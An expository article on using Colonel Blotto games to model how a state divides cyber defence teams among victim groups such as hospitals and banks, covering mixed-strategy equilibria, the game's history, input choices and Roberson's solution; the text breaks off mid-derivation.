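# Colonel Blotto games for allocating a state's cyber defences among victim groups

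## The allocation problem and the game that models it

A Colonel Blotto game models two sides that divide limited resources among several simultaneous contests. Whichever side commits more to a contest wins it, and neither side sees the other's division before making its own. Economists and political scientists have used the model to study advertising and election campaigns, and military analysts have used it to study the defence of positions. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) applies it to computer security, where a defender spreads computing power and security software over a set of websites and an attacker tries to compromise as many of them as possible.

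A state that protects its own institutions from a rival's hackers has an allocation problem of the same kind. Suppose the state has 15 cyber defence teams to divide among five groups of potential victims: hospitals, banks, energy firms, local government and small firms. The rival has 9 attack teams. A rival that expects the natural split of three defence teams per group can send four teams to the hospitals and four to the banks and breach both, even though the state has far more teams in total.

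### Players, allocations and payoff

The players are the defender, a state that protects the victim groups, and the attacker, a rival that tries to breach them. A victim group is a set of potential victims that the model treats as one contest; mathematicians call it a battlefield. A side's capacity is the total resource it can spread over the groups, here 15 teams for the defender and 9 for the attacker. The capacity ratio is the weaker side's capacity divided by the stronger side's, here 9/15 or 0.6.

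An allocation is a complete division of a side's capacity among the groups. The defender might put 4 teams on hospitals, 4 on banks, 3 on energy firms, 2 on local government and 2 on small firms, or 4-4-3-2-2 for short, with the groups always in that order. If teams cannot be split, the defender has 3,876 possible allocations and the attacker has 715.

The winning rule determines the result for each group from the amounts the two sides commit to it. In the classic game, the larger amount wins. As the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains, winning by a hundred soldiers is no better than winning by one, so players benefit from winning narrowly and keeping the surplus for other contests. A tie rule determines the result when both sides commit the same amount to a group. In the running example, a tie scores zero for both sides, and all groups have the same group value, meaning that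 they count equally in the result.

With those rules the payoff to the defender is the share of groups won minus the share lost. In the notation of Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, slightly adapted:

payoff = (1/n) × [sign(d₁ − a₁) + sign(d₂ − a₂) + … + sign(dₙ − aₙ)]

Here n is the number of groups, and dᵢ and aᵢ are the numbers of teams that the defender and the attacker commit to group i. The sign function equals +1 when the defender has more teams there, −1 when the attacker has more, and 0 when they tie. If the defender plays 4-4-3-2-2 and the attacker plays 0-0-3-3-3, the defender holds the hospitals and banks, ties on the energy firms and loses the other two groups, so the payoff is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0. The number of groups lost is often easier to work with. If a tie counts as half a loss, it equals n × (1 − payoff)/2, which is 2.5 in this example.

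The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's payoff is the defender's with the opposite sign. Real breaches seldom work like this, since a ransomware gang may collect far less than a closed hospital costs. The assumption is still cautious for the defender, because it means planning against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible by the defender's own measure.

### Why a fixed plan fails

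Suppose the defender commits to one allocation and the attacker knows it. The defender has an average of 3 teams per group, so the two least-defended groups have at most 6 between them. To win both, the attacker needs one more team than the defender in each, which takes at most 8 of its 9 teams. The defender therefore loses at least two groups under any fixed plan, and more under most.

| Defender's fixed plan | A best reply by the attacker | Groups lost |
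|---|---|---|
| 3-3-3-3-3 | 4-4-1-0-0 | 2 |
| 4-4-3-2-2 | 0-0-3-3-3 | 2.5 |
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 0-0-4-3-2 | 3 |
| 5-5-5-0-0 | 0-0-6-2-1 | 3 |
| 15-0-0-0-0 | 0-3-2-2-2 | 4 |

The even spread is as good as any fixed plan can be, and it still gives up two groups to a side with three-fifths of the defender's capacity. (Against only two attack teams it would hold everything, and the defender would have no reason to look further.)

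The attacker has the same problem, but worse. A defender who knows where the nine attack teams are going can prevent every breach by putting one more team than the attacker on each of the five groups. That takes 9 + 5 = 14 teams, and the defender has 15.

The attacker can guess the plan without stealing it, because people's choices are predictable. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes a hide-and-seek game with a row of boxes in which 45% of hiders and 54% of seekers picked the same box. According to the textbook, defenders in particular tend to think about what they are protecting and overlook how it appears to an adversary, so they often make the obvious choice. Assigning three teams to each of five groups is a very obvious choice.

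The defender can do better by making the allocation unpredictable. A mixed strategy picks an allocation at random with stated probabilities. For example, 5-4-3-2-1 is a bad plan when the attacker knows it, but the defender can draw lots to decide which group gets five teams, which gets four, and so on. Each group then has an equal chance of receiving 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 teams, and these probabilities are the group's marginal distribution. An attacker who sends five teams to one group wins it with probability 4/5 and ties with probability 1/5, for an expected gain of 0.9 of a group. Sending the other four teams to a second group adds 0.7, for a total of 1.6, and no other way of dividing nine teams does better.

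With the same 15 teams in the same five portions, the defender loses 3 groups if the attacker knows which group has which portion, and at most 1.6 on average if the attacker does not. The limit of 1.6 holds even if the attacker knows the five portions and that the defender assigns them by lot, as long as the result of the draw stays secret.

Drawing lots over 5-4-3-2-1 is close to the best the defender can do, though a better mixed strategy exists. Dziubiński's formula for a case like this one puts the defender's best guaranteed payoff at one minus the capacity ratio, or 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. This corresponds to an expected loss of 5 × (1 − 0.4)/2 = 1.5 groups, which later sections derive. The best mixed strategy therefore saves half a group on average compared with the best fixed plan, using the same number of teams.

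### The minimax guarantee

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the running example, no pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium. If the attacker's plan is a best reply to the defender's, the defender loses at least two groups. If the defender's plan is a best reply to the attacker's, the defender loses none, so the two plans cannot be best replies to each other.

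Some games have an equilibrium in fixed plans. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, explain how to find one in a table of outcomes that has one side's plans as rows and the other's as columns. The equilibrium is at a saddle point, an entry that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Where one exists, a side can announce its plan without harm, because the opponent cannot use the information. The game of 15 teams against 9 has no saddle point, so secrecy has value in it.

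Without randomising, the defender can guarantee losing no more than 2 groups, but the attacker cannot guarantee breaching any. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that mixed strategies remove this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans. The most that one side can guarantee itself then equals the least to which the other side can hold it, and this amount is called the game value. In the running example, the two guarantees meet at 1.5 groups (a payoff of 0.4). The defender has a mixed strategy that loses at most 1.5 groups on average whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that breaches at least 1.5 on average whatever the defender does.

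The defender's guarantee is useful to a government because it holds whatever the rival does, whether or not the rival is clever, well informed or interested in the same targets. For example, a rival that sends all nine teams to the hospitals breaches at most one group. Paarporn and Marden, who write for control engineers, liken the game value to the worst-case bounds that these engineers use to design controllers that limit the harm from any possible disturbance.

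The defender also does not have to work out which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. A Blotto game can have many equilibria, but Dziubiński points out that in a finite zero-sum game they all give the same payoff, and that any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Two states that found their equilibrium strategies by different methods, without communicating, would still reach a payoff of 1.5.

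A strategy that is safe against every opponent takes no special advantage of a weak one. If the rival sent all nine teams to the hospitals every time, a defender who was sure of it could put ten teams there and lose nothing. A defender playing Dziubiński's equilibrium strategy, which never puts more than five teams on one group, would lose the hospitals every time. The figure of 1.5 is also an average. The defender may lose more in any one round, and a state that could not survive a single bad round should want to know how bad a round can get. The guarantee also assumes the rival has nine teams. If the rival has 12, the same formula gives a payoff of 0.2 and an expected loss of 2 groups.

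### Where the game came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. Paarporn and Marden credit his 1921 paper with a solution for two equal sides and three equal contests, but Dziubiński, who gives a more detailed account of who solved which case, dates that solution to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville. Borel introduced mixed strategies before von Neumann, as Nakayama recounts in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, but he had no minimax theorem.

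In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel had initiated game theory, and von Neumann disagreed. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds it believable that von Neumann worked independently, as he claimed. Von Neumann presented his work at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and sent off the manuscript in July 1927, but he did not have a note submitted to the Academy of Sciences in Paris until May 1928. The delay makes sense if, as he said, he first heard of Borel's papers while correcting the proofs of his own paper.

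The name "Colonel Blotto" came later. Paarporn and Marden trace it to *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a 1950 RAND Corporation memorandum that Gross and Wagner wrote for the US Air Force. But Grometstein and Shoham found the colonel in a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote as if readers already knew of him, and in a 1933 puzzle book by Hubert Phillips. In Phillips's puzzle, Colonel Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, where three enemy units are hiding in an unknown arrangement.

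Gross and Wagner had Blotto and an unnamed enemy fight over a set of hills, with forces that each side could divide as finely as it liked. They solved the game completely for two hills, but for three hills only when the two sides had equal forces, and for more than three only when the hills were also of equal value. A contest of 15 against 9 over five groups stayed unsolved for more than fifty years, until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and three or more contests of equal value. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*, studied the version in which units cannot be split and found optimal strategies for every case with equal forces. For unequal forces such as 15 and 9, Hart gave a lower bound on the stronger side's payoff. Dziubiński proved in November 2025 that the payoff for 15 against 9 is exactly 0.4.

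## Choosing the groups, the units, the capacities and the winning rule

The expected loss of 1.5 groups depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, the unit, the two capacities and the winning rule. A poor choice can change the answer more than any refinement of the mathematics.

### Grouping the victims

In a Blotto game, a unit counts only in the group a side commits it to. That describes hospitals and banks well enough if a team working in a hospital does nothing for a bank. But if both buy their email and file storage from the same company, a team that secures the company protects both groups, and an attacker who breaks into it reaches both.

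For each pair of groups, the analyst can ask whether a team assigned to one would noticeably reduce breaches in the other. If it would, and they share almost all their systems, the analyst can merge them into one contest that counts double. If they share a company that is only one of several ways in for attackers, that company can be a group of its own. Benkő, Parti and Biczók (2026), in *Cybercrime and Prevention*, similarly treat attacks through suppliers on a single organisation as one of eight contests, alongside break-ins at the premises and impersonation of the authorities.

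The same paper has a second model, in which a state defends its whole population against five kinds of fraud, each treated as a contest: fake technical support, calls from fake grandchildren, impersonation of companies or government bodies, investment scams and romance scams. Grouping by method of attack does badly on the test, because money spent on one contest also helps in another. Benkő and colleagues count calling back to verify a request among the general protections against deception, and a pensioner who has learned to do that is safer from both fake grandchildren and fake tax officials. The main reason for grouping by victim is that a team working inside hospitals has less effect outside them.

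Groups can also be separate in their protection and still share the damage. No defence team at a power company secures a hospital's computers, but a power cut may close the hospital. Ferdowsi, Saad and colleagues (2016), in *A Colonel Blotto Game for Interdependence-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems Security in Smart Cities*, handle this by leaving the contests separate and raising the value of any target whose failure spreads. Their formula, in simplified notation, is:

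value of target i = (hᵢ + sum over the other targets j of vⱼᵢ × hⱼ) / total

Here hᵢ is what target i is worth by itself, vⱼᵢ is how badly the failure of i affects target j, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. Suppose that each of the five victim groups is worth 1 by itself, and that losing the energy firms also removes half the value of the hospitals and a tenth of the value of each of the other three groups. The energy firms then count for 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 out of a total of 5.8, or 31% instead of 20%. Because the groups are no longer worth the same, the game's solution changes.

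The members of a group also need to share something that a team can defend. If the "hospitals" group consists of 200 hospitals with separate networks, three teams cannot protect them all, because an attacker can pick a hospital where no team is present. An accurate model would then need 200 contests for the hospitals alone. If the hospitals share a patient-record system and a national network, three teams working on those can plausibly protect most of the group.

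Dziubiński's formula for the payoff, one minus the capacity ratio, does not depend on the number of groups. If capacity can be divided finely, splitting the five groups into ten equal ones leaves the expected share lost at 30%. An analyst unsure whether to separate large banks from small ones can therefore use the test of shared protection to decide.

### Units and scarcity

Using a unit in one place must make it unavailable elsewhere. A response team meets this condition while it is deployed, and it is easy to count. The US Cyber Mission Force, which reached its planned strength of 133 teams in 2018, included 68 Cyber Protection Teams. These teams mainly defend military networks, so 68 would overstate the capacity available for hospitals and banks. Equipment can also serve as the unit, as in Paarporn and Marden's example of an operator with fifteen intrusion detection sensors and twenty-five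 industrial control loops to watch.

Analyst hours are a finer unit than teams. Fifteen teams of ten people, each working 40 hours a week, provide 6,000 hours a week, which a state can divide among victim groups more evenly than 15 teams. But the finer unit can be misleading, because a breach investigation may need four people for a fortnight, and one hour at each of 6,000 organisations would achieve almost nothing. If there is a smallest useful deployment, it is a better unit than the hour.

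Money is a useful unit because both sides use it. Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis (2022), in *Smart City Defense Game*, model a terrorist organisation that attacks a city's physical sites while spreading disinformation online, and they treat all capacities as budgets. The emergency service spends its budget on police, medical staff and equipment, and the information agency spends its own on staff or cloud computing. The attacker can buy people, weapons, computing for automated accounts, or the help of hired hackers. However, converting money into these resources takes time, so a government can treat money as its capacity when planning next year's budget but not when facing a campaign this week, when it has only the teams it has already trained.

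Whatever the unit, the input that runs out first limits the state's capacity. If a team needs one senior investigator and four analysts, a state with 15 senior investigators and 80 analysts has enough analysts for 20 teams but can field only 15. Hiring more analysts would not raise its capacity. Capacity also depends on how many teams are available, so a state with 20 teams, a quarter of them always in training or on leave, has a capacity of 15.

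Some things that strengthen a state's defences should stay out of the total:

- Security staff whom a bank or hospital employs itself. The state cannot move them, so they are not part of what it allocates.
- Measures that protect every group at once, such as a warning about a newly discovered flaw or a security update from a software maker.
- Work that protects none of the groups, such as the defence of military networks.

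The attacker's total needs the same pruning. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Multi-Echelon Cyber Warfare Theory*, list among the resources of cyber warfare skilled people, physical access, AI tools and knowledge of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. People fit the game because a hacker at work on a bank is not at work on a hospital, but knowledge of a flaw does not, because an attacker can use it against both at once. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which Yang and Zhu cite, spread through a single flaw in Windows and hit hospitals among many other organisations. A Blotto game with 9 attack units is a better description of the follow-up work that hackers must do one victim at a time than of an event like that.

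### Putting attack and defence in one unit

Nine attack teams can be compared directly with fifteen defence teams only if one attack team offsets one defence team. To remove that assumption, let the effectiveness factor e be the number of defence teams that one attack team offsets. The attacker then wins group i when e × aᵢ is greater than dᵢ, and its total capacity is equivalent to e × 9 defence teams.

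Suppose one attack team offsets two defence teams. The attacker's capacity becomes 18, and the defender, with 15, is now the weaker side. The capacity ratio is 15/18, or 0.83. The formula gives the stronger side a payoff of 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, so the defender's payoff is −0.17. Its expected loss is 5 × (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 2.9 groups, which is almost double the earlier figure even though the number of teams hasn't changed.

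| Defence teams that one attack team offsets | Attacker's capacity, in defence teams | Capacity ratio | Stronger side | Groups lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.48 | Defender | 1.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.60 | Defender | 1.5 |
| 1⅓ | 12 | 0.80 | Defender | 2.0 |
| 1⅔ | 15 | 1.00 | Neither | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.83 | Attacker | 2.9 |

These figures treat capacity as finely divisible, although an attack team that counts as two units cannot be split. The capacity ratio rises to 1 and then falls again, so anyone who quotes it should also state which side is stronger. With a factor of 2, the defender would need 30 teams to bring its expected loss back to 1.5 groups.

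One way to estimate the factor is to run exercises. Suppose one attack team tries to break into a copy of a hospital network ten times against each number of defence teams. It succeeds nine times against one defence team, five times against two and twice against three. Two defence teams make the contest even, so the factor is about 2. This estimate is rough, because a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80% could easily produce five successes in ten attempts. It also needs checking with two attack teams against four defence teams. If the attackers then win most of the time, attack teams reinforce one another and no constant factor describes them.

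The factor may also differ between groups. If an attack team offsets one defence team at a bank but three at a small firm, nine attack teams count as 9 units against the banks and 27 against the small firms. The attacker then has no single capacity, so the game has no single capacity ratio. An analyst can solve the game twice, with the lowest and the highest plausible factor, or use numerical methods that apply a separate factor in each group.

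The analyst now includes the measures left out of the total. If the state requires every group to use stronger login checks, and this makes each attack team 10% less effective, the attacker's capacity falls from 9 to 8.1 and the expected loss falls from 1.5 groups to 1.35. The defender would need about 1.7 extra teams to achieve the same reduction. A government can compare the cost of those teams with the cost of the login checks.

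### The winning rule

The rule that the larger amount wins has no meaning until the analyst defines what counts as losing a group. Losing the hospitals might mean that one clinic's records leak, or that emergency departments across the country close for a day. A single attack team may offset many defence teams under the first definition, while one defence team may be able to hold off several attack teams under the second. The analyst therefore has to choose the definition before estimating the effectiveness factor, and the exercises should use the same definition.

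Published models also differ on ties. Paarporn and Marden award every tie to one named side and note that changing this has no significant effect on the basic results. Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis split the value of a tied target in half. The choice rarely matters when capacity is finely divisible, because exact ties are rare, but it can matter a lot when capacity comes in whole teams. An attacker who wins ties and knows that the defender has three teams on every group can send 3-3-3-0-0 and take three groups. If the defender wins ties, the attacker needs four teams for each breach and can take only two groups. Giving ties to the defender makes sense where groups have some security of their own, since the attacker has to overcome that as well. The running example keeps the neutral rule.

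The larger-amount rule is a strong simplification. In the hospital exercise above, the attack team beat three defence teams in two attempts out of ten, but under the rule it would never have won. Under other winning rules, extra defence improves the odds without guaranteeing a win.

### How earlier cyber models chose their inputs

*Colonel Blotto in the Phishing War* (Chia and Chuang, 2011) was an early application of the game to computer security. It models phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. According to Benkő and colleagues, the attackers in the model divide limited effort among potential victims while the defenders divide their monitoring and protection, and even modest defences can substantially reduce the success of a large campaign if they are well distributed. In a 2016 sequel with Yanling Chen, Chia and Chuang let both sides keep moving their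 resources from target to target.

Minghui Min and colleagues (2018) took processing power as the defender's resource in *Defense Against Advanced Persistent Threats in Dynamic Cloud Storage*. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled intruder who stays hidden in a system for a long time. Benkő and colleagues report that a learning algorithm for dividing the processing power improved protection. Processing power is a good unit because the operator of a storage system knows exactly how much it has, while a state's supply of skilled investigators is harder to measure.

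The smart-city model of Ferdowsi and colleagues has nine computer nodes, each of which controls one physical node, such as a station in a transport network. A node's own worth depends on how many people use it, which they tie to its distance from the city centre. They assume, without measuring it, that the defender has 2.5 times the attacker's resources. With full information on both sides, the defender holds 80% of the total value and the attacker takes 20%. This matches the formula used here, because the difference between the shares, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, equals one minus the capacity ratio of 0.4. If the attacker does not know how failures spread, the defender's share rises only to between 80.3% and 81.3% in the three nine-node examples. In these examples, hiding the links between targets helps the defender far less than a few extra teams would.

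Yang and Zhu's multi-echelon theory is the most ambitious of these frameworks. It divides cyber warfare into five levels (policy, strategic, operational, tactical and technical) and assigns a different game to each. At the policy level, countries form alliances, set a total budget B and attach weights w to their goals. At the strategic level, each side divides its resources among kinds of operation such as deception, disruption, surveillance and deterrence. Yang and Zhu call this a "Blotto-like" game and write the defender's payoff, in slightly simplified notation, as:

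payoff = sum over operations k of w(k) × f(d(k), a(k); θ)

Here d(k) and a(k) are the resources that the two sides commit to operation k, f maps them to a result, and θ is the state of technology. If the side with more resources wins the whole operation under f, the strategic level becomes an ordinary Blotto game with unequal values.

The results of the lower levels then determine f. The resources that the defender commits to an operation limit spending in the phases of a campaign, each phase limits what the individual engagements can do, and the outcomes of those engagements in turn affect the value of the operation. Yang and Zhu define a warfare equilibrium as a state in which all the levels are consistent. In that state, the government has no reason to change its budget and weights, given the outcomes they produce.

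A state that protects victim groups can use the formula to decide how many teams to fund, since the 15 teams are what a ministry agreed to pay for. By the formula, the state would lose 1.9 groups on average with 12 teams, 1.5 with 15 and 1.25 with 18. Going from 12 to 15 teams therefore saves about 0.4 of a group, and going from 15 to 18 saves another 0.25. The ministry can weigh those savings against the cost of the extra teams.

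The theory is harder to apply as it stands because its contests are kinds of operation, which overlap. Surveillance helps deception, and both may help deterrence. It is also unclear what it would mean for an attacker to outspend a defender on deterrence. Replacing the operations with victim groups would avoid both problems without changing the formula. Yang and Zhu illustrate the theory with a hypothetical Chinese campaign against Taiwan, matching each phase to a type of game, but they do not quantify the budgets, the weights or the function f.

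Benkő and colleagues set each state's number of defence troops according to its budget for cybersecurity projects per million inhabitants. A state gets 5 troops if it spends less than €5 million, 10 if it spends €5 million to €10 million, and 15 if it spends more than €10 million. Hungary, at €2.26 million, gets 5, and Finland, at €19.02 million, gets 15. Official spending figures for the United States were not available, so they used an index of government capacity and gave the country 15.

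The attacker's number of troops comes from a score for how attractive the country is as a target. A country gets up to five points each for visibility (the number of social media users), inertia (a weak rating in a global cybersecurity index), value (national income per person) and accessibility (internet use and a widely spoken language). Hungary scores 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12, Finland 1 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 11 and the United States 5 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 16.

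The paper then lists the possible allocations and ranks the defender's by how often each one succeeds against the attacker's. The best allocation wins 74% of the time for Finland, 25% for the United States and 12% for Hungary. These rates count every possible attack equally and are not equilibrium results. A rival who plans its attacks would not choose among them at random.

The inputs have problems of their own:

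- Finland's budget per inhabitant is more than eight times Hungary's, but it gets only three times as many troops.
- Defence depends on spending per inhabitant, while one part of the attack score depends on the absolute number of social media users. A large country therefore attracts more attackers for its size without gaining any defenders for it.
- Nothing shows that one point of attractiveness offsets one step of spending. The model has an effectiveness factor of 1 that nobody estimated.

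Unlike a plain Blotto game, however, the model allows defence spending to reduce the attack. Benkő and colleagues estimate that Hungary could reach the middle band for about €27 million a year. If the money also lifted its cybersecurity rating into the top class, its attackers would fall from 12 to 11. The contest would change from 5 against 12 to 10 against 11.

In their model for organisations, the number of defence troops equals the percentage of the IT budget that goes to security. An insurer that spends 20% gets 20 troops, and a wood processor that spends 5% gets 5. This measure ignores the size of the budget, so a firm that spends €100,000 out of €1 million has the same capacity as one that spends €100 million out of €1 billion. For an electricity company with 15 troops against an attacker with 16, they report that the contests the defender favours are worth 13 and those the attacker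 favours 14, and conclude that the attacker can do more harm. However, the values they list for those contests add up to 14 for the defender and 13 for the attacker.

| Model | Contests | Unit | Source of the capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | Nine nodes of a city system | Security tools and malware | Assumed ratio of 2.5 |
| Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis | Physical sites and online spaces | Money | Left open, since the solution covers any budgets |
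| Yang and Zhu | Kinds of operation | General resources | Set at the policy level, without numbers |
| Benkő and colleagues, states | Five kinds of fraud | Troops | Spending bands and an attractiveness score |
| Benkő and colleagues, organisations | Eight kinds of attack | Troops | Security's share of the IT budget and a score |

No published model appears to divide a state's defences among groups of victims and use measured capacities for both sides. Benkő and colleagues come closest. They use real states and spending data, but their contests are types of fraud, not victim groups, and their attack capacity is a score. The figures of 15 and 9 in the running example are also illustrative.

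### How AI changes the capacities

AI affects the choice of unit because it shortens the time needed to turn money into capacity. Sikeridis and Devetsikiotis let the attacker buy computing for coordinated AI agents that spread disinformation, and let the defender buy computing for language models that help to identify it. A government can rent computing much faster than it can train an investigator, so the more of the work AI can do, the better money becomes as a unit, even for a short campaign.

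In Yang and Zhu's formula, AI enters through θ, the state of technology, which changes what a given amount of resources achieves. In a Blotto game with teams, the effectiveness factor corresponds to θ. If AI doubles the output of every team on both sides, the capacity ratio stays at 0.6 and the expected loss stays at 1.5 groups. If it doubles the output of attack teams but raises the output of defence teams by only half, one attack team offsets 1⅓ defence teams and the expected loss rises to 2 groups. The defender should therefore look at the relative gain, because reports on how much AI has improved attackers are not enough on their own to estimate the loss.

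AI may be weakening the protection that a less common language gives against fraud. Benkő and colleagues give a country one attack point fewer if its official language is not among the ten most widely spoken. They accept that AI makes it easier to write convincing fraud in any language, but argue that native speakers can still spot AI-generated text and speech more easily in less common languages. If AI removed that protection, Finland would face 12 attack troops instead of 11. In a plain game over five equal groups, without the other details of their model, its expected loss would rise from 1.8 groups to 2. Benkő and colleagues did not test how well Finnish or Hungarian speakers recognise AI-generated fraud, so their claim about native speakers rests on judgement.

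A more general argument starts from the search for software flaws. If AI finds flaws in proportion to the computing power bought, a defender who searches a system harder than the attacker will tend to find the dangerous flaws first. Security then depends on outspending the attacker on each system, which is almost exactly the winning rule of a Blotto game.

Under this argument, the amount of computing the defender needs depends on what the groups share. Suppose five groups each run their own software and the attacker has 9 units of computing. The attacker can aim all 9 at any one group, so a defender who wants to be sure of holding every group needs 10 units on each, or 50 in total. The total is high because the defender must cover the whole attack surface (all the places where an attacker could get in), while the attacker needs only one of them. If all five groups run the same software, one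 search protects them all, and 10 units are enough. Common software is therefore best left out of the Blotto game and searched once for everyone.

Most states also do not need to keep every group safe. With secret, randomised allocations, 15 defensive units against an attacker's 9 already protect 3.5 of the five groups on average. Cutting the expected loss from 1.5 groups to 1 would take about 22 or 23 units, far fewer than the 50 needed to keep every group safe.

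A stronger objection to the outspending argument is that finding a flaw does not fix it. A hospital may be able to install updates only at night, and some medical equipment may not accept them at all. If repair capacity runs out first, more computing adds nothing to the defender's capacity, just as more analysts added nothing when the state was short of senior investigators. The attacker has no repairs to make, so it does not face this limit. In the extreme case, AI triples what attack teams can do and defence teams gain nothing, so the contest becomes 27 against 15 and the defender loses 3.6 groups on average.

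But the defender has advantages too. A software maker can search its code for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen the product, and a single update can then protect every customer who installs it. The attacker's and defender's advantages move the effectiveness factor θ in opposite directions, and Yang and Zhu give no value for θ that would show which effect is larger. Until someone measures it, a state that uses the game should solve it for a range of factors, say from 0.8 to 2. In the running example, expected losses vary between 1.2 and 2.9 groups over that range, and the stronger side changes.

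## Solving the game when capacity can be divided freely

The game of 15 defence teams against 9 attack teams has a simple solution if both sides can divide their capacity as finely as they like, for example by sending a group 2.7 teams' worth of analyst hours. The defender gives each group a random amount between 0 and 6 teams, with every amount equally likely. The attacker picks three of the five groups at random and attacks each with an amount drawn the same way. Each side chooses its amounts so that they add up to exactly its total capacity. The attacker then breaches 1.5 groups on average, and neither side can gain by changing its plan.

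### Roberson's theorem

These strategies follow from Roberson's 2006 theorem for groups of equal value. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, restate it in full. The weaker side's result depends on the capacity ratio, r, and the number of groups, n:

| Capacity ratio r | Weaker side's expected share of the groups | The same range with five groups |
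|---|---|---|
| 2/n to 1 | r/2 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²r) | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| Between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) | (2m − 2)/(mn²) | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| 1/n or less | 0 | 0.2 or less |

Here m is r/(1 − (n − 1)r), rounded up to a whole number. The stronger side wins the rest. The running example falls in the first row.

Roberson's *Errata* (2010) corrects two small errors in the 2006 paper. A ratio of exactly 2/n belongs to the range below it, though both formulas give the same share there. When the ratio is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the stronger side's optimal marginal distributions are not unique, contrary to the 2006 paper. Neither correction changes the shares in the table.

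### Why the amounts are uniform

Suppose the attacker sends x teams to the hospitals. Its chance of breaching them is the probability that the defender has fewer than x teams there. Dividing that chance by x gives the return per team. If some amounts gave a higher return than others, the attacker would use those amounts more often.

An attacker can exploit the shuffled 5-4-3-2-1 plan by sending amounts just above a whole number of teams. Sending slightly more than one team to a group beats the smallest portion and wins with probability 1/5. Sending 1.9 teams uses almost twice as much capacity and wins no more often. With this strategy, the attacker breaches 1.6 groups on average.

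The defender can remove these advantages by making the attacker's chance of winning a group rise in exact proportion to the amount it sends there. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) gives an informal argument of this kind for a game with several equal players. With two players, the defender's amount in each group must therefore be uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum.

The defender's capacity determines the maximum allocation to any one group. With 15 teams for five groups, the defender averages 3 teams per group. A uniform amount between 0 and 6 averages 3, so the maximum is 6. In general, with n groups, the maximum is 2/n of the stronger side's capacity.

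The attacker has to leave the defender without bargains too, so when it attacks a group, its amount is also uniform between 0 and 6 and has an average of 3. But the attacker has only 9/5 = 1.8 teams per group. It can therefore attack each group with probability 1.8/3 = 0.6, and it skips the group with probability 0.4. For amounts x from 0 to 6, the two marginal distributions are:

probability that the defender commits at most x = x/6

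probability that the attacker commits at most x = 0.4 + 0.6 × x/6

For other capacities, 2/n of the stronger side's capacity replaces 6, r replaces 0.6 and 1 − r replaces 0.4.

Only the weaker side, here the attacker, can skip groups without being exploited. If the defender also left groups empty with some probability, the attacker could send a tiny amount to all five and win the empty ones using almost none of its capacity. In their survey of such games, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) call the weaker side's plan "guerrilla warfare". They call the stronger side's plan "stochastic complete coverage", because every group receives something but the amounts are random.

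### Why no deviation pays

Checking that these strategies form an equilibrium takes a few lines of arithmetic, following a proof by Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*. Suppose the attacker knows the defender's marginal distributions and sends amounts a₁ to a₅, which add up to at most 9. It wins group i with probability aᵢ/6 if aᵢ is 6 or less. Above 6 it wins for certain, which is less than aᵢ/6. So:

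expected breaches ≤ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅)/6 ≤ 9/6 = 1.5

The attacker gets exactly 1.5 from any allocation that uses all nine teams and puts no more than 6 on any group. Sending 1.8 teams to every group gives the same result as sending 6 to the banks and 3 to the energy firms. Sending all nine to the hospitals is worse, because it breaches only one group.

Now suppose the defender knows the attacker's marginal distributions and commits d₁ to d₅. It holds group i with probability at most 0.4 + 0.1 × dᵢ, because the attacker skips the group with probability 0.4 and each defence team adds 0.1. Adding up the five groups gives:

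expected groups held ≤ 5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.5

Both bounds equal 1.5 breaches, so that is the value of the game. The same steps with letters in place of numbers show that the weaker side wins a fraction r/2 of the groups.

The exact probabilities matter even though each side is indifferent between many allocations. If the defender departs from the uniform distribution, the attacker can again win more groups with the same capacity, as with the shuffled 5-4-3-2-1. When r is above 2/n, every equilibrium has these same marginal distributions.

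### Making the amounts add up

The arithmetic above used only the marginal distributions. Roberson and Kvasov (2010) explain why in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*. A side's expected result is a sum over the groups, so the opponent's average result doesn't depend on whether a high amount for hospitals tends to go with a low amount for banks. This does matter to the side allocating the teams, because it must have enough of them to cover the total.

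If the defender drew five independent amounts between 0 and 6, they would add up to 15 only on average. The total could reach 30, and it would exceed 18 in 22.5% of draws. In half the draws the defender would have teams left over. An allocation cannot exceed the defender's capacity of 15, so for the total to average 15, it must be exactly 15 every time.

With five groups, this is easy to arrange. The defender divides them into a pair, which shares 6 teams, and a trio, which shares 9:

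- In the pair, one group receives a random amount v, uniform between 0 and 6, and the other receives 6 − v.
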